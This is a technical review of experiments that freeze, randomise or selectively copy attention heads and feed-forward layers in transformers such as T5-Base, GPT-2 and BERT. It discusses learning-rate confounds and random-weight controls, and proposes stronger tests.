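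Fixing a head's attention pattern directly can reduce the problem. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes a method that gives some heads a fixed attention pattern partway through training, while their value and output weights keep learning. Changes elsewhere in the model then cannot affect which positions these heads attend to. The method picks the heads whose patterns vary least, and in T5-Base it would probably suit only heads that attend by position. A head that locates the next clause by its verb would stop working if its pattern were the same for every sentence.

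Aguilar's experiments test whether a model keeps old abilities while it learns something unrelated, whereas An and colleagues' test whether a model reuses a rule with new symbols. In the four Qwen3-1.7B comparisons above, new-task accuracy was about 0.99 with or without freezing, so they provide no evidence that freezing helped the model learn.

The two questions are connected, because An and colleagues attribute their gain to freezing, which they say prevents forgetting. If they are right, a T5-Base model with frozen abstract heads should also do better on deep sentences from task A after it has learned B. Nobody seems to have tried this. If the model did no better, that would be only moderate evidence against the explanation, since it could forget how to write A's formulas and still keep the rule.

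### Training random heads and freezing the rest

Other recent studies have used random heads in the opposite experiment, training a few heads and freezing everything else. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied why vision-language models struggle to match a point on an object in one image with the corresponding point in another. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that compare the two images, then trained small additions to their query and key weights.

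Training the chosen heads raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%, but training other heads gave about 25 of those 28 points. Accuracy reached 67.7% when Zhang trained the same number of random heads from the same layers, and 67.9% with random heads that attended across images about as much as the chosen ones. The gain alone therefore doesn't show that the chosen heads were the bottleneck. They kept a 3.6-point advantage over the layer-matched heads, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. With only three layer-matched sets, though, a rank-based test could not have given a p-value below 0.25.

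Random heads may do so well partly because training them changes the inputs of the chosen ones. After Zhang trained the random heads that matched the chosen ones in attention, the chosen heads were better at distinguishing right matches from wrong ones, although their own weights hadn't changed.

To measure this effect more directly, Zhang trained small additions to the attention weights of all layers, which raised accuracy by 34.8 points. Copying only the 32 heads' attention patterns from the trained model into the original one recovered about 34% of that gain. Patterns recomputed from the original query and key weights and the inputs those heads receive in the trained model recovered 28%, while patterns recomputed from the trained weights and the original inputs recovered only 4%. So even though training could change these heads' weights, it altered their behaviour mainly by changing their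 inputs. Freezing their query and key weights would probably have prevented little of the change.

The choice of heads mattered more in *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which trains two of the 16 heads in each layer of an image encoder. Training the chosen two improved the target task more than training all 16 or training two random heads, which generalised poorly. But training all 16 preserved general knowledge slightly better than training the chosen two, so training fewer heads doesn't always preserve more of what a model already knows.

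### A stronger head-freezing test for T5-Base

These results suggest how to repeat An and colleagues' test in a way that could settle whether the abstract heads are special:

1. Generate two separate batches of deeply nested sentences. Use the first to rank the heads of the task A model before it trains on B, then fix the list of 36. Keep the second batch for the final scores.
2. Draw 19 random sets that match the abstract heads in the number of heads from each attention sub-layer. Exclude the abstract heads wherever a sub-layer has enough others.
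3. For each of the three word lists, start 21 runs from the same task A model, with the same seed and the same order of examples. One run freezes nothing, one freezes the abstract heads, and 19 freeze the random sets. Restore the frozen weights after every step and check that they are identical at the end.
4. Test all 21 runs at the same training step. Subtract the score of the run with nothing frozen, average each set's gain over the three word lists, and rank the 20 averages.

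If the abstract heads rank first, the p-value is 0.05. The 63 runs would take about 1,070 GPU-hours. Lowering the smallest possible p-value to 0.01 would require 99 random sets and about 5,200 GPU-hours.

Whether 19 random sets are enough depends on the noise. Suppose the gains of different random sets have a standard deviation of 2 points on one word list. Averages over three lists would then have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the best of 19 random sets would typically be 2.1 points above the mean. A set with a true advantage of 3.8 points would usually still rank first. If the standard deviation were 4 points per list, the best random set would typically be 4.3 points above the mean, and a set with the same advantage would fail to rank first more than half the time.

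Two more sets of heads would be worth adding. One would match the abstract heads in how much fine-tuning disturbs their outputs, as described above. The other would combine the dozen heads that clearly stood out in An and colleagues' ranking with 24 random ones, to test whether the other 24 heads in their set of 36 contribute anything. Aguilar ran an equivalent test on feed-forward weights. Keeping the top 5% and choosing the rest at random gave DINOv3 an accuracy of 0.286 on images, compared with 0.446 for the full ranking and 0.190 for a fully random set, so the lower-ranked weights mattered a lot.

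The test also needs a contrast task with more room for improvement than task C, such as the version of task A with nested inputs. Training on this task with nothing frozen, with the abstract heads frozen, and with each of three of the random sets frozen would take another 255 GPU-hours across all the word lists. If freezing the abstract heads helps for some reason other than A's rule, it should help at least as much on this task. A similar gain could also mean that the heads hold something the two versions of A share, such as how to write the formulas. Repeating the comparison with the versions of A that change the output would help distinguish these two explanations.

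## Freezing all attention or the whole network body

An and colleagues froze about 3% of T5-Base's weights. Two years earlier, in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues froze more than 99.9% of GPT-2's weights and applied the model to images, logic and proteins. It did about as well as transformers trained on those tasks from scratch. GPT-2 had been pretrained only on text, so its attention and feed-forward weights seemed to hold very general computation, more abstract than grammar.

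That conclusion depended on a learning rate that suited the frozen model but not the models it was compared with. The same problem could affect any gain from freezing, including the 3.8-point gain for T5-Base.

### GPT-2 with a frozen body

Lu and colleagues mostly used the 12-layer GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. They froze its body, meaning all the attention and feed-forward layers. They trained a new input layer, which turns each piece of data (such as a 4 × 4 patch of pixels) into a vector, and a new output layer, which picks the answer. They also trained the scale and shift of every layer normalisation and the vectors that mark each token's position. To sort photographs into ten categories, they trained about 107,000 weights, or 0.086% of the model.

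The new input layer handles each token separately, and the output layer reads only the last position, so only the frozen attention layers can combine information from several tokens. When the model compared two strings of bits, its first layer attended to exactly the two bits needed for each answer.

The table gives accuracy in percent. In ListOps, the model must find the value of a nested expression, such as the largest of 4, 3 and the smaller of 2 and 3. The protein task has 1,195 possible answers.

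| Task | Frozen pretrained body | Whole model trained from scratch | Frozen random body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a string of bits | 100 | 100 | 75.8 |
| Comparing two strings of bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 38.4 | 38 | 34.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0 | 99.1 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 68.2 | 70.3 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel per token | 38.6 | 42 | 36.1 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 9 | 9.3 |

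The middle column is a weak baseline. Three of its numbers come from other papers, and the CIFAR-10 score comes from a model with only three layers, because larger ones were hard to train on such small datasets. Lu and colleagues saw that difficulty as an argument for freezing. When they unfroze the body of the pretrained 12-layer model, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.2% to 32.9%.

### The learning rate

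They had used a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ for every transformer on every task except the protein one. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. For each kind of model, they picked the best rate on validation examples, then measured accuracy on separate test examples and averaged it over three seeds. They also fixed the ListOps data, in which the original code had truncated long expressions and dropped the closing brackets.

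| Body | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Unfrozen, random | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Unfrozen, pretrained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

When each model uses a suitable learning rate, freezing the body lowers accuracy on every task. The frozen pretrained model no longer matches one trained from scratch, and trails it by 11.5 points on ListOps and CIFAR-10.

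The rate of $10^{-3}$ lies just below the point where the unfrozen models collapse. Large updates can wreck an unfrozen body, but they can't touch a frozen one, so a high rate makes freezing look good. The next table subtracts the accuracy of the unfrozen pretrained model from that of the frozen one:

| Task | Effect of freezing at a rate of $10^{-3}$ (Lu and colleagues) | Effect of freezing at the best rates (Rothermel and colleagues) |
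|---|---|---|
| ListOps | +2.6 | −10.2 |
| MNIST | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | +35.3 | −11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel per token | +17.6 | −13.1 |

(The ListOps figures also differ because of the repaired data.)

On CIFAR-10, freezing nearly closed the gap between training and test scores, but only because the model learned the training images much less well. The unfrozen pretrained model scored 98.7% on its training images and 77.1% on the test images, while the frozen one scored 67.8% and 65.5%. This counts against another argument for freezing, that it prevents overfitting.

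Part of the original claim held up. When both bodies are frozen, the pretrained one beats the randomly initialized one on all four tasks, by 0.5 to 10.5 points. Later work on other kinds of data supports this.

*Better Together* (2025) reports that an image classifier did better when its layers started from BERT's weights than from random values, whether or not those layers were frozen. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) adapted a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model to forecast series of numbers. A fully trainable model that started from random weights needed 2.3 times as many training steps as the pretrained model to match it when the pretrained body was frozen, and 6.8 times as many when all the pretrained weights could change. Pretraining therefore helped in both cases, but more when the body could change.

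### Gains measured at one learning rate

To show that freezing helps, a study should compare the best frozen model with the best unfrozen one. If $s(\eta)$ is the score at learning rate $\eta$, the gain is

$$\max_{\eta}\, s_{\text{frozen}}(\eta) - \max_{\eta}\, s_{\text{unfrozen}}(\eta)$$

Comparing models at a single learning rate can make the worse one look better. On ListOps, Rothermel and colleagues found that the four kinds of model ranked differently at each learning rate they tried between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$.

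An and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for their grammar tasks, a hundred times lower than the one that led Lu and colleagues to a mistaken conclusion. T5-Base did not collapse at this rate, scoring 92.8% with nothing frozen. But slight damage from fine-tuning would be enough to explain the 3.8-point gain from freezing, and an even lower learning rate might have prevented that damage just as well.

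Freezing random heads gained only 0.1 points, which is some evidence that the abstract heads work best unchanged. But the abstract heads could just be unusually sensitive to large updates. If a lower learning rate with nothing frozen also gave 96.6%, the abstract heads would still differ from random ones, but it would no longer follow that they work best unchanged.

A sweep could test this with five learning rates, three seeds and three treatments (nothing frozen, the abstract heads frozen, and one random set frozen). The 45 runs would take about 765 GPU-hours. Researchers should choose the learning rate for each treatment using deeply nested sentences that don't appear in the final test. Runs at the lowest rates might also need more than 100,000 steps.

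The sweep by Rothermel and colleagues doesn't rule out a benefit from freezing part of a body. Lu and colleagues reached 80.0% on CIFAR-10 when they trained all the feed-forward layers and the last attention layer and froze the other attention layers. The fully unfrozen model reached 77.7% after the sweep, but the comparison isn't fair because Rothermel and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for validation.

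### What a random body can do

Comparing a frozen pretrained body with an unfrozen one shows whether freezing helps. To tell whether pretraining stored anything useful in the body, the frozen pretrained body must also be compared with a frozen random one. Without that comparison, a high score from the frozen pretrained body is weak evidence, because the trained parts around it may be able to do the task with almost any body.

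Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, showed how far this can go. They froze two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. The tasks were adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199, finding the value that follows a given marker in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance. The table gives median accuracy over ten random starts, in percent:

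| Task | Random body, width 1,024 | Random body, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding a value in a list | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Balancing brackets | 100 | 87.3 | 100 |

Width is the length of the vector for each token. A wide random network responds differently to inputs in different directions, and training can move the token vectors into a small set of directions where the random layers happen to compute the right answer. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. In the remainder task, the vectors for the numbers formed a circle, as they do in fully trained models.

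The test for that task used pairs of numbers absent from training. A frozen body can therefore support correct answers on new combinations of symbols even if it never learned the rule. In the toy task from An and colleagues, a random body with well-chosen vectors for the Greek letters might turn unseen strings such as γδ into ΓΔ.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a suitable prompt of numerical vectors can make a random one-layer attention network approximate any function in a broad class without training.

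In practice, random bodies have clear limits. When Zhong and Andreas trained models of width 128 to memorise arbitrary associations, the fully trained model learned 80.5% and the one with a random body learned 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a model of width 512 with a random body predicted text about as well as a fully trained model of width 32. Both tasks seem to need more directions than the trained embeddings can usefully pick out.

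In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze only the query and key weights at random values and trained the rest. The model still found values in a list 97% of the time, compared with 100% for a fully trained one. When they instead fixed the attention pattern itself at random, accuracy fell to 11%. Random query and key weights work because the other layers can learn to produce inputs that lead to a useful attention pattern.

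### Random parts in translation models

*Not all parameters are born equal* (Bogoychev, 2020) applied the same control to one component at a time. All untrained parts stayed at their random starting values. The first column of scores is for a Turkish–English translation model with 213 million weights, and the second is for an English language model with 38 million.

| Parts trained | Translation, BLEU (higher is better) | Language modelling, perplexity (lower is better) |
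|---|---|---|
| All | 24.3 | 37.4 |
| All but embeddings | 22.6 | 118.4 |
| All but attention | 22.3 | 47.5 |
| All but feed-forward layers | 23.2 | 50.3 |
| Attention only | 21.5 | 209.3 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 20.8 | 157.3 |
| Embeddings only | 4.4 | 131.7 |

The translation model lost only 2 BLEU points when its attention was frozen at random values. If the frozen attention had come from a pretrained model, such a small loss would have looked like evidence that the pretrained attention suited the new task. Bogoychev therefore advises researchers to try a random frozen version of a component before transferring a pretrained one.

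Random components also contribute to performance. When Bogoychev replaced the random attention matrices with ones that copy their input, the score fell from 22.3 to 19.4. The same change to the feed-forward layers lowered it by only 0.3 points.

The results depend heavily on the task. Training only the embeddings was enough for the four algorithmic tasks but nearly useless for translation, and random embeddings hurt language modelling far more than translation, so each task needs its own random control.

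### Making the control fair

A random body can also do badly for reasons unrelated to what pretraining teaches, such as weights of the wrong scale. Lu and colleagues tested this by drawing random weights with the same mean and spread as the pretrained weights in each layer. On ListOps, this raised accuracy from 34.3% to 37.4%, about three quarters of the way to the pretrained body's 38.4%. It also closed most of the gap on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, though, it lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.5%, so the scale of the weights can't explain the whole benefit of pretraining.

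The learning rate also affects the control. The random body trailed the pretrained one by 6.3 points on MNIST at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, but by only 0.5 points in the sweep by Rothermel and colleagues.

The problem of scale also arises in *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026), which froze one layer of a much larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, and trained small networks around it to move cubes with a simulated robot arm. The pretrained layer succeeded 60% of the time on average, and a random version about 1%. But the random version did not divide the query-key products by the usual constant, and that omission alone could have made it fail. A second random layer that included the division scored zero, but it was run only once. One of the three runs with the pretrained layer also scored zero, so a single run is too few to tell whether the missing division mattered.

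Baselines trained from scratch need the same scrutiny. On a recall task where guessing gives 50% error, Bektursun reports 5% error for frozen Gemma layers and 44% for a small transformer trained from scratch. Zhong and Andreas solved a similar task with a random body, so the small transformer's failure is probably due to its training set-up, in which only two learning rates were tried.

Researchers could adapt this control to T5-Base by freezing the whole body after task A and training only the token vectors on task B. They could then repeat this with three other bodies: one with only general pretraining, one trained on a contrast task, and one with random weights of the right scale. If the body from task A did clearly best on deep nesting, its attention and feed-forward weights must have kept something useful from A. If it did no better than the others, it might still hold the rule but need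 some adjustment to work with B. Testing the four bodies with three word lists and three learning rates would take about 610 GPU-hours.

### Freezing attention while a model learns to read long texts

Freezing all the attention weights is a less drastic step than freezing the whole body. In the long-text experiment by Tokui and colleagues, the models had 0.6 billion weights and had already trained on 100 billion tokens, in stretches of 4,096. They then trained on another 8 billion tokens in stretches of 262,144, either with every weight trainable or with the attention matrices frozen. The scores are averages over three runs on a 100-point retrieval test:

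| Head width | Before long-text training | Before, with sharper attention | After, attention matrices frozen | After, everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 17.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 38.9 | 41.2 |

"Sharper attention" means multiplying the model's query vectors by a number that grows with position, up to about 1.5 at the end of the longest texts. This involves no training. Tokui and colleagues used it as the baseline and measured changes of −0.01, 3.97 and 7.35 points with frozen matrices, from narrowest to widest heads. Training the matrices too adds another 2.19, 1.85 and 2.32 points.

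The result for narrow heads depends on the baseline. Compared with the unmodified models, long-text training with frozen attention matrices added 10 points at width 128 and about 15 at the other widths. Much of that gain could come from learning to sharpen attention, because the scales that normalise the queries and keys remained trainable and could still change the attention patterns.

The trend with head width is also uncertain. At width 128, the three gains over the sharpened baseline were −5.1, 7.1 and −2.0 points, and at width 512 they were 11.0, 9.4 and 1.6. The extra benefit of training the matrices is small but more consistent, since it was positive in eight of the nine pairs of runs.

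Most of the heads that retrieve information were in place before the long-text training. Tokui and colleagues counted heads that passed a fixed threshold for attending to the right piece of text. Across the nine fully trained models, 65 heads passed, and 51 of them had passed beforehand with sharper attention. Of the 14 new ones, at least 10 also appeared when the matrices were frozen, so changes in those heads' inputs or in the trainable scales must have been enough to make those heads retrieve.

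These results suggest that attention weights from ordinary pretraining are largely reusable for longer texts. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for the 160-million-weight Pythia model. With its attention heads frozen, the model memorised about 40 tokens of a passage that appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, roughly 80% as many as when all its weights were trainable.

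Reusable attention can still benefit from further training, however. In the long-text experiment, full training scored about 2 points higher than freezing attention, whereas An and colleagues found that freezing 36 heads raised the score. The two findings are compatible, because a few heads might benefit from freezing even if most benefit from training.

The 2-point advantage of full training may depend on the learning rate, since Tokui and colleagues used a single rate of $10^{-4}$ for both conditions. The fully trained models ended with a slightly higher average training loss than the frozen ones, despite having more trainable weights. The differences are within the noise, but they could mean that the rate was too high for the attention matrices. If so, a learning-rate sweep might increase the advantage.

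The experiment also lacks a control with random attention weights. Given Dong and colleagues' retrieval scores with random query and key weights, some of the improvement might not require pretrained attention. Randomizing the query and key weights before the long-text training would test this, though the model would probably need far more than 8 billion tokens to recover its ordinary language ability.

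## Copying or resetting attention and feed-forward weights

Freezing experiments can miss weights that store a skill but need some training before they suit a new task. Selective transfer avoids this problem by keeping the pretrained weights of some components, resetting the others to random values, and then training the whole model on the new task.

### Good starting points and weights to leave alone

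Let $C$ be the set of weights that the researcher copies, $\theta_i^{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained value of weight $i$ and $r_i$ a random value. Training starts from

$$\theta_i^{(0)} = \begin{cases} \theta_i^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } i \in C \\ r_i & \text{if } i \notin C \end{cases}$$

and then updates every weight. The choice of $C$ only affects where training begins, so the experiment tests which weights make a good starting point. A freezing experiment tests which weights work best if they never change.

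These can be different weights, because a good starting point may still be some distance from where training ends. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) measures that distance for attention matrices as

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert W^{\text{after}} - W^{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert W^{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. In models that had first trained on artificial grammars, music or a cellular automaton, the average $\delta$ during later training on language was about 0.34. That was less than in models that started from random weights, which suggests that some of the earlier learning was reusable. (Trained matrices may also start out larger, which would make the same change look smaller.) But even these useful weights moved by about a third of their size, and freezing would have prevented that.

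Selective transfer can measure either the gain from copying only a component $C$, $s(C) - s(\text{nothing})$, or the loss from resetting only $C$, $s(\text{everything}) - s(\text{everything but } C)$, where $s(X)$ is the final score after copying $X$. The two numbers would be equal if components contributed independently, but they can be very different if two components help only when copied together.

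### Resetting whole layers of BERT

In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Tamkin, Singh and colleagues reset whole layers of the 12-layer BERT. They preferred this to freezing or removing layers because it keeps the architecture and the number of trainable weights the same in every comparison.

Which layers mattered depended on the task. When the model had to decide whether a sentence answers a question, almost all the benefit came from the first four layers. Resetting the middle layers was especially damaging on film reviews. When the model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, the benefit was spread more evenly across the layers.

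Which layers mattered also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Tamkin and colleagues kept the first few layers, reset the rest and fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples. With more examples, the early layers usually accounted for more of the improvement, perhaps because a large dataset lets the model relearn what the later layers had held. An and colleagues ran their layer and head experiments with only one size of task B, so they might have identified different layers with a smaller or larger one.

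Pretrained weights can be a worse starting point than random ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, reset the top layers of the 24-layer BERT to random values and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over 20 seeds, the reset raised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.4%. With longer fine-tuning, the scores were 67.5% without the reset and 68.8% with it, so the pretrained top layers had mostly slowed learning. If a model scores low after a component is copied into it, it may therefore just need more training.

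### Attention weights from simple tasks

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues used selective transfer in *Procedural Pretraining* to compare attention with feed-forward layers. Procedural pretraining means training a model on data generated by a simple program, such as strings of balanced brackets, before its main training. Their smallest models have two layers with four heads each and represent each token with only 16 numbers.

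One of their tests is retrieval. The model reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then sees one of the markers again and must output its value. From random weights, it reaches 11.3%. The table gives average accuracy over ten seeds for eight of the nine first tasks:

| First task | Everything copied | Attention only | Feed-forward layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
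| Reversing a sequence | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Tracking a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Deleting a given symbol | 52.6 | 91.8 | 8.4 |
| Removing repeated symbols | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Merging two sequences | 9.8 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| Balancing four types of bracket | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

The attention weights alone raise accuracy on five of the tasks from 11.3% to between 89% and 99%. This is better evidence of where the skill is stored than any of the freezing experiments on T5-Base. The feed-forward layers started from random values, so they could not have already contained the skill.

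It is harder to explain why copying everything works so much worse. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported the jump from 18.8% to 99.0% in an earlier paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. They think the feed-forward layers hold mechanisms specific to the first task, which then interfere with learning the next one.

But the two conditions also differ in their embeddings. When they copied everything, they started every token with the same vector, the average of the pretrained token vectors, so the model could not at first tell one marker from another. When they copied only attention, each token started with its own random vector. The shared vector can't make the task unlearnable, because the bracket model reached 98.3% with everything copied. But it could slow training, and the models had only 10,000 steps to learn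 retrieval. Copying both attention and feed-forward layers, with random token vectors and more training steps, would show how much of the 80-point gap is due to the feed-forward layers.

The bracket task has the opposite pattern. Copying everything adds 87 points to the random start, while copying only attention adds 0.3 and copying only the feed-forward layers subtracts 2.6. Testing one component at a time would miss the useful structure if it depends on both kinds of layer, or on something that only the full copy includes, such as the position embeddings, and either might be the case here.

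### Reversed addition and a combined model

Jiang and colleagues describe reversed addition as an exception to the advantage of copying attention. In this task, the model adds two ten-digit numbers written backwards, so it can carry digits in the order it writes them. On this task, copying only the feed-forward layers scored higher than copying only attention for eight of the nine first tasks.

However, none of those feed-forward scores, which ranged from 55.2% to 75.8%, beat the random start's average of 76.4%. Copying only attention usually did much worse, scoring 45.2% after the copying task, for example. Copying attention therefore hurt performance here, and there is no sign that the feed-forward layers carried a useful skill by themselves. Only copying the whole model helped, and only after some first tasks, such as the cellular automaton (91.1%). Even this gain is uncertain because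 the scores vary so much between seeds (the random start has a standard deviation of 23 points).

They also built a model from two others. They took the attention layers from a model trained to remove repeated symbols and the feed-forward layers from one trained on the cellular automaton, then trained the combination on each test:

| Starting weights | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Average |
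|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 57.4 |
| Attention from removing repeats | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 | 80.6 |
| Feed-forward layers from the automaton | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 54.9 |
| Both | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |

The combination has the best average, and it is impressive that parts from two separately trained models work together. But most of its improvement over attention alone comes from reversed addition, where it scores 28.5 points higher than attention alone but only 6.5 points higher than the random start, a difference within the noise. The automaton's feed-forward layers may therefore mainly undo the harm from the copied attention. Shuffling the feed-forward weights within each layer before combining them with the attention layers could test whether their exact arrangement matters.

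### Controls for simpler explanations

Training on any first task changes a model in ways that have little to do with a rule, such as changing the size of the weights and making some attention heads focus on fewer positions. Jiang and colleagues tested several of these changes as possible explanations.

In one control, they shuffled the symbols in each training sequence of the first task. In another, they trained on the normal sequences, then shuffled the learned weights within each layer. Accuracy in percent was:

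| Test | Random start | Best copied weights | Copied weights, shuffled | First task with shuffled sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 | 10.3 |
| Addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| Reversed addition | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 69.9 |

(For retrieval and reversed addition, the last column uses a different first task from the other copied weights. Without shuffling, its scores were within about a point of theirs.)

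Shuffling the sequences keeps the symbols and their frequencies but removes the order. The benefit then disappears on all four tests, so extra training on the same symbols is not enough to produce it. This control doesn't show which rule matters, because a shuffled sequence has hardly any rule to learn.

The first tasks already included a better contrast task, a version of the bracket data in which brackets can cross, as in ([)], instead of nesting. With four types of bracket, retrieval accuracy was 98.3% after pretraining on nested brackets and 7.3% after pretraining on crossing ones. Both versions use the same eight symbols and the same sequence length, so the difference must come from how the brackets are arranged.

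Shuffling the weights keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. This removes nearly all the benefit on retrieval, but the shuffled weights keep 11.5 of the 16 points gained on sorting, so most of the sorting gain could come from weights of a suitable size. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that sorting keeps part of its benefit, but their general conclusion that rescaling can't explain the gains fits retrieval and addition much better than sorting.

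The share of the benefit that comes from the size of the weights seems to vary widely between studies. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) reports that random weights with the same statistics as a model trained on a simple synthetic task closed 39% of the gap to ordinary pretraining on text. Lowering a single number, the initial scale of the normalisation before each attention sub-layer, closed 21% of the gap on average over six tasks.

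Jiang and colleagues also added random noise to the copied weights. Retrieval accuracy fell from 98.9% to 50.8% with a noise level of 0.05 and to 32.9% with 0.10. They interpret this as evidence that the precise values matter. But the noise itself can also be harmful. On sorting, accuracy with the noisiest weights was 37.9%, far below the 82.7% from a random start. On reversed addition, accuracy showed no clear trend, at 74.0%, 91.0% and 83.6% as noise increased. Shuffling is a more informative test because it leaves the distribution of weights unchanged.

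A last control tested whether sharp attention is enough to help retrieval. After training on the stack task and then on retrieval, five of the eight heads concentrated on about two positions each. Jiang and colleagues trained a model from random weights with a penalty that pushed three heads towards the same degree of focus. It did much worse at retrieval than the model with copied heads, so heads have to attend to the right positions, not just to fewer of them.

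### Code, ordinary text and cellular automata

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 small, which they trained on code or text after a brief procedural stage. Copying only attention worked best for Java code with few or no comments, while copying only the feed-forward layers worked best for Wikipedia articles and web text. The model needed 42% of the web text to match a model without procedural pretraining when they copied only the feed-forward layers, compared with 55% when they copied everything. Copying everything worked best for documented code and maths word problems.

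They suggest that attention helps with structured data, that feed-forward layers help with language, and that mixed data needs both. The result for language is puzzling, because the procedural data contained no words or facts. The learning rate was also about six times higher for the articles and web text than for the Java code, and a high rate might quickly overwrite useful attention weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since full copying worked best for both documented code, which used the high rate, and maths, which used the low one. Running the Java and Wikipedia experiments at the same set of learning rates would help show how much the rate matters.

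In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about language. Their first task uses a 12 × 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small random network determines each cell's next state from the cell and its neighbours. Every sequence uses a new network, so the model must work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one.

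They trained models on 164 million tokens of this data, then on text or code. For the model with 1.6 billion weights, perplexity fell from 14.66 to 13.82 on web text and from 1.92 to 1.84 on code. They then reset one part of the model at a time before the second stage. Resetting attention hurt results the most on both kinds of data. Keeping the feed-forward and normalisation weights made no real difference on code and made results worse on web text.

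Both studies find that attention is important for code, but their results differ for ordinary text. The difference may come from the task each model was trained on first. Feed-forward layers trained on grid patterns might be less suited to text than layers trained to sort or merge sequences. The difference may also come from what each study reset. Jiang and colleagues kept one component and reset the other, while Lee and colleagues mostly reset one component and kept the rest of the model. A component can be useful by itself and still be dispensable, or even harmful, when the other components are present. Testing these explanations would require each study to run the other's version of the test.

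For larger models, Lee and colleagues have stronger evidence than Jiang and colleagues that the benefit doesn't come from the size of the weights. In a model with 400 million weights, training on the automata lowered perplexity on web text from 17.83 to 16.32. Random weights with matching basic statistics lowered it only to 17.77, 4% of that improvement. Setting the attention weights by a formula that imitates patterns in trained models gave 17.81.

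They also looked for a specific skill in the attention heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. After training on the automata, 22 times as many heads passed a test for this behaviour as in random models. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the random heads' scores, so about 1% of random heads passed and roughly 22% of trained heads did, some of which may show the behaviour only weakly. The result makes it plausible that attention carried over a general ability to match and copy. Showing that these heads caused the better perplexity would take a further experiment, such as resetting only those heads.

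### Predicting the properties of molecules

In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar first tasks help a model with chemistry. Their model has 44 million weights and reads molecules as strings of symbols. They trained it on five kinds of generated data, then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 molecules to predict how readily each dissolves in fat compared with water.

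The token embeddings stayed at fixed random values during the first stage, and no learned embeddings were transferred. Different embeddings therefore can't explain these results, though they might explain those of the retrieval experiment. For nested brackets, crossing brackets and reversed sequences, copying only attention worked at least as well as copying all the layers. Copying only the feed-forward layers lost most of the benefit. For a task about shortest paths in a network, neither part was enough alone. Cellular automata gave no clear benefit however the weights were copied.

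Across studies of pretraining on nested brackets, the attention weights alone were enough to transfer the benefit to molecule tasks but not to retrieval. The studies' models and set-ups differ in many ways, but where a transferable skill is stored probably depends on the downstream task as well as the pretraining task.

Each kind of data had only one pretraining run, with three fine-tuning seeds, so some of the differences between kinds might come from chance in pretraining. The control with shuffled sequences is more convincing because it removed the benefit for all five kinds of data.

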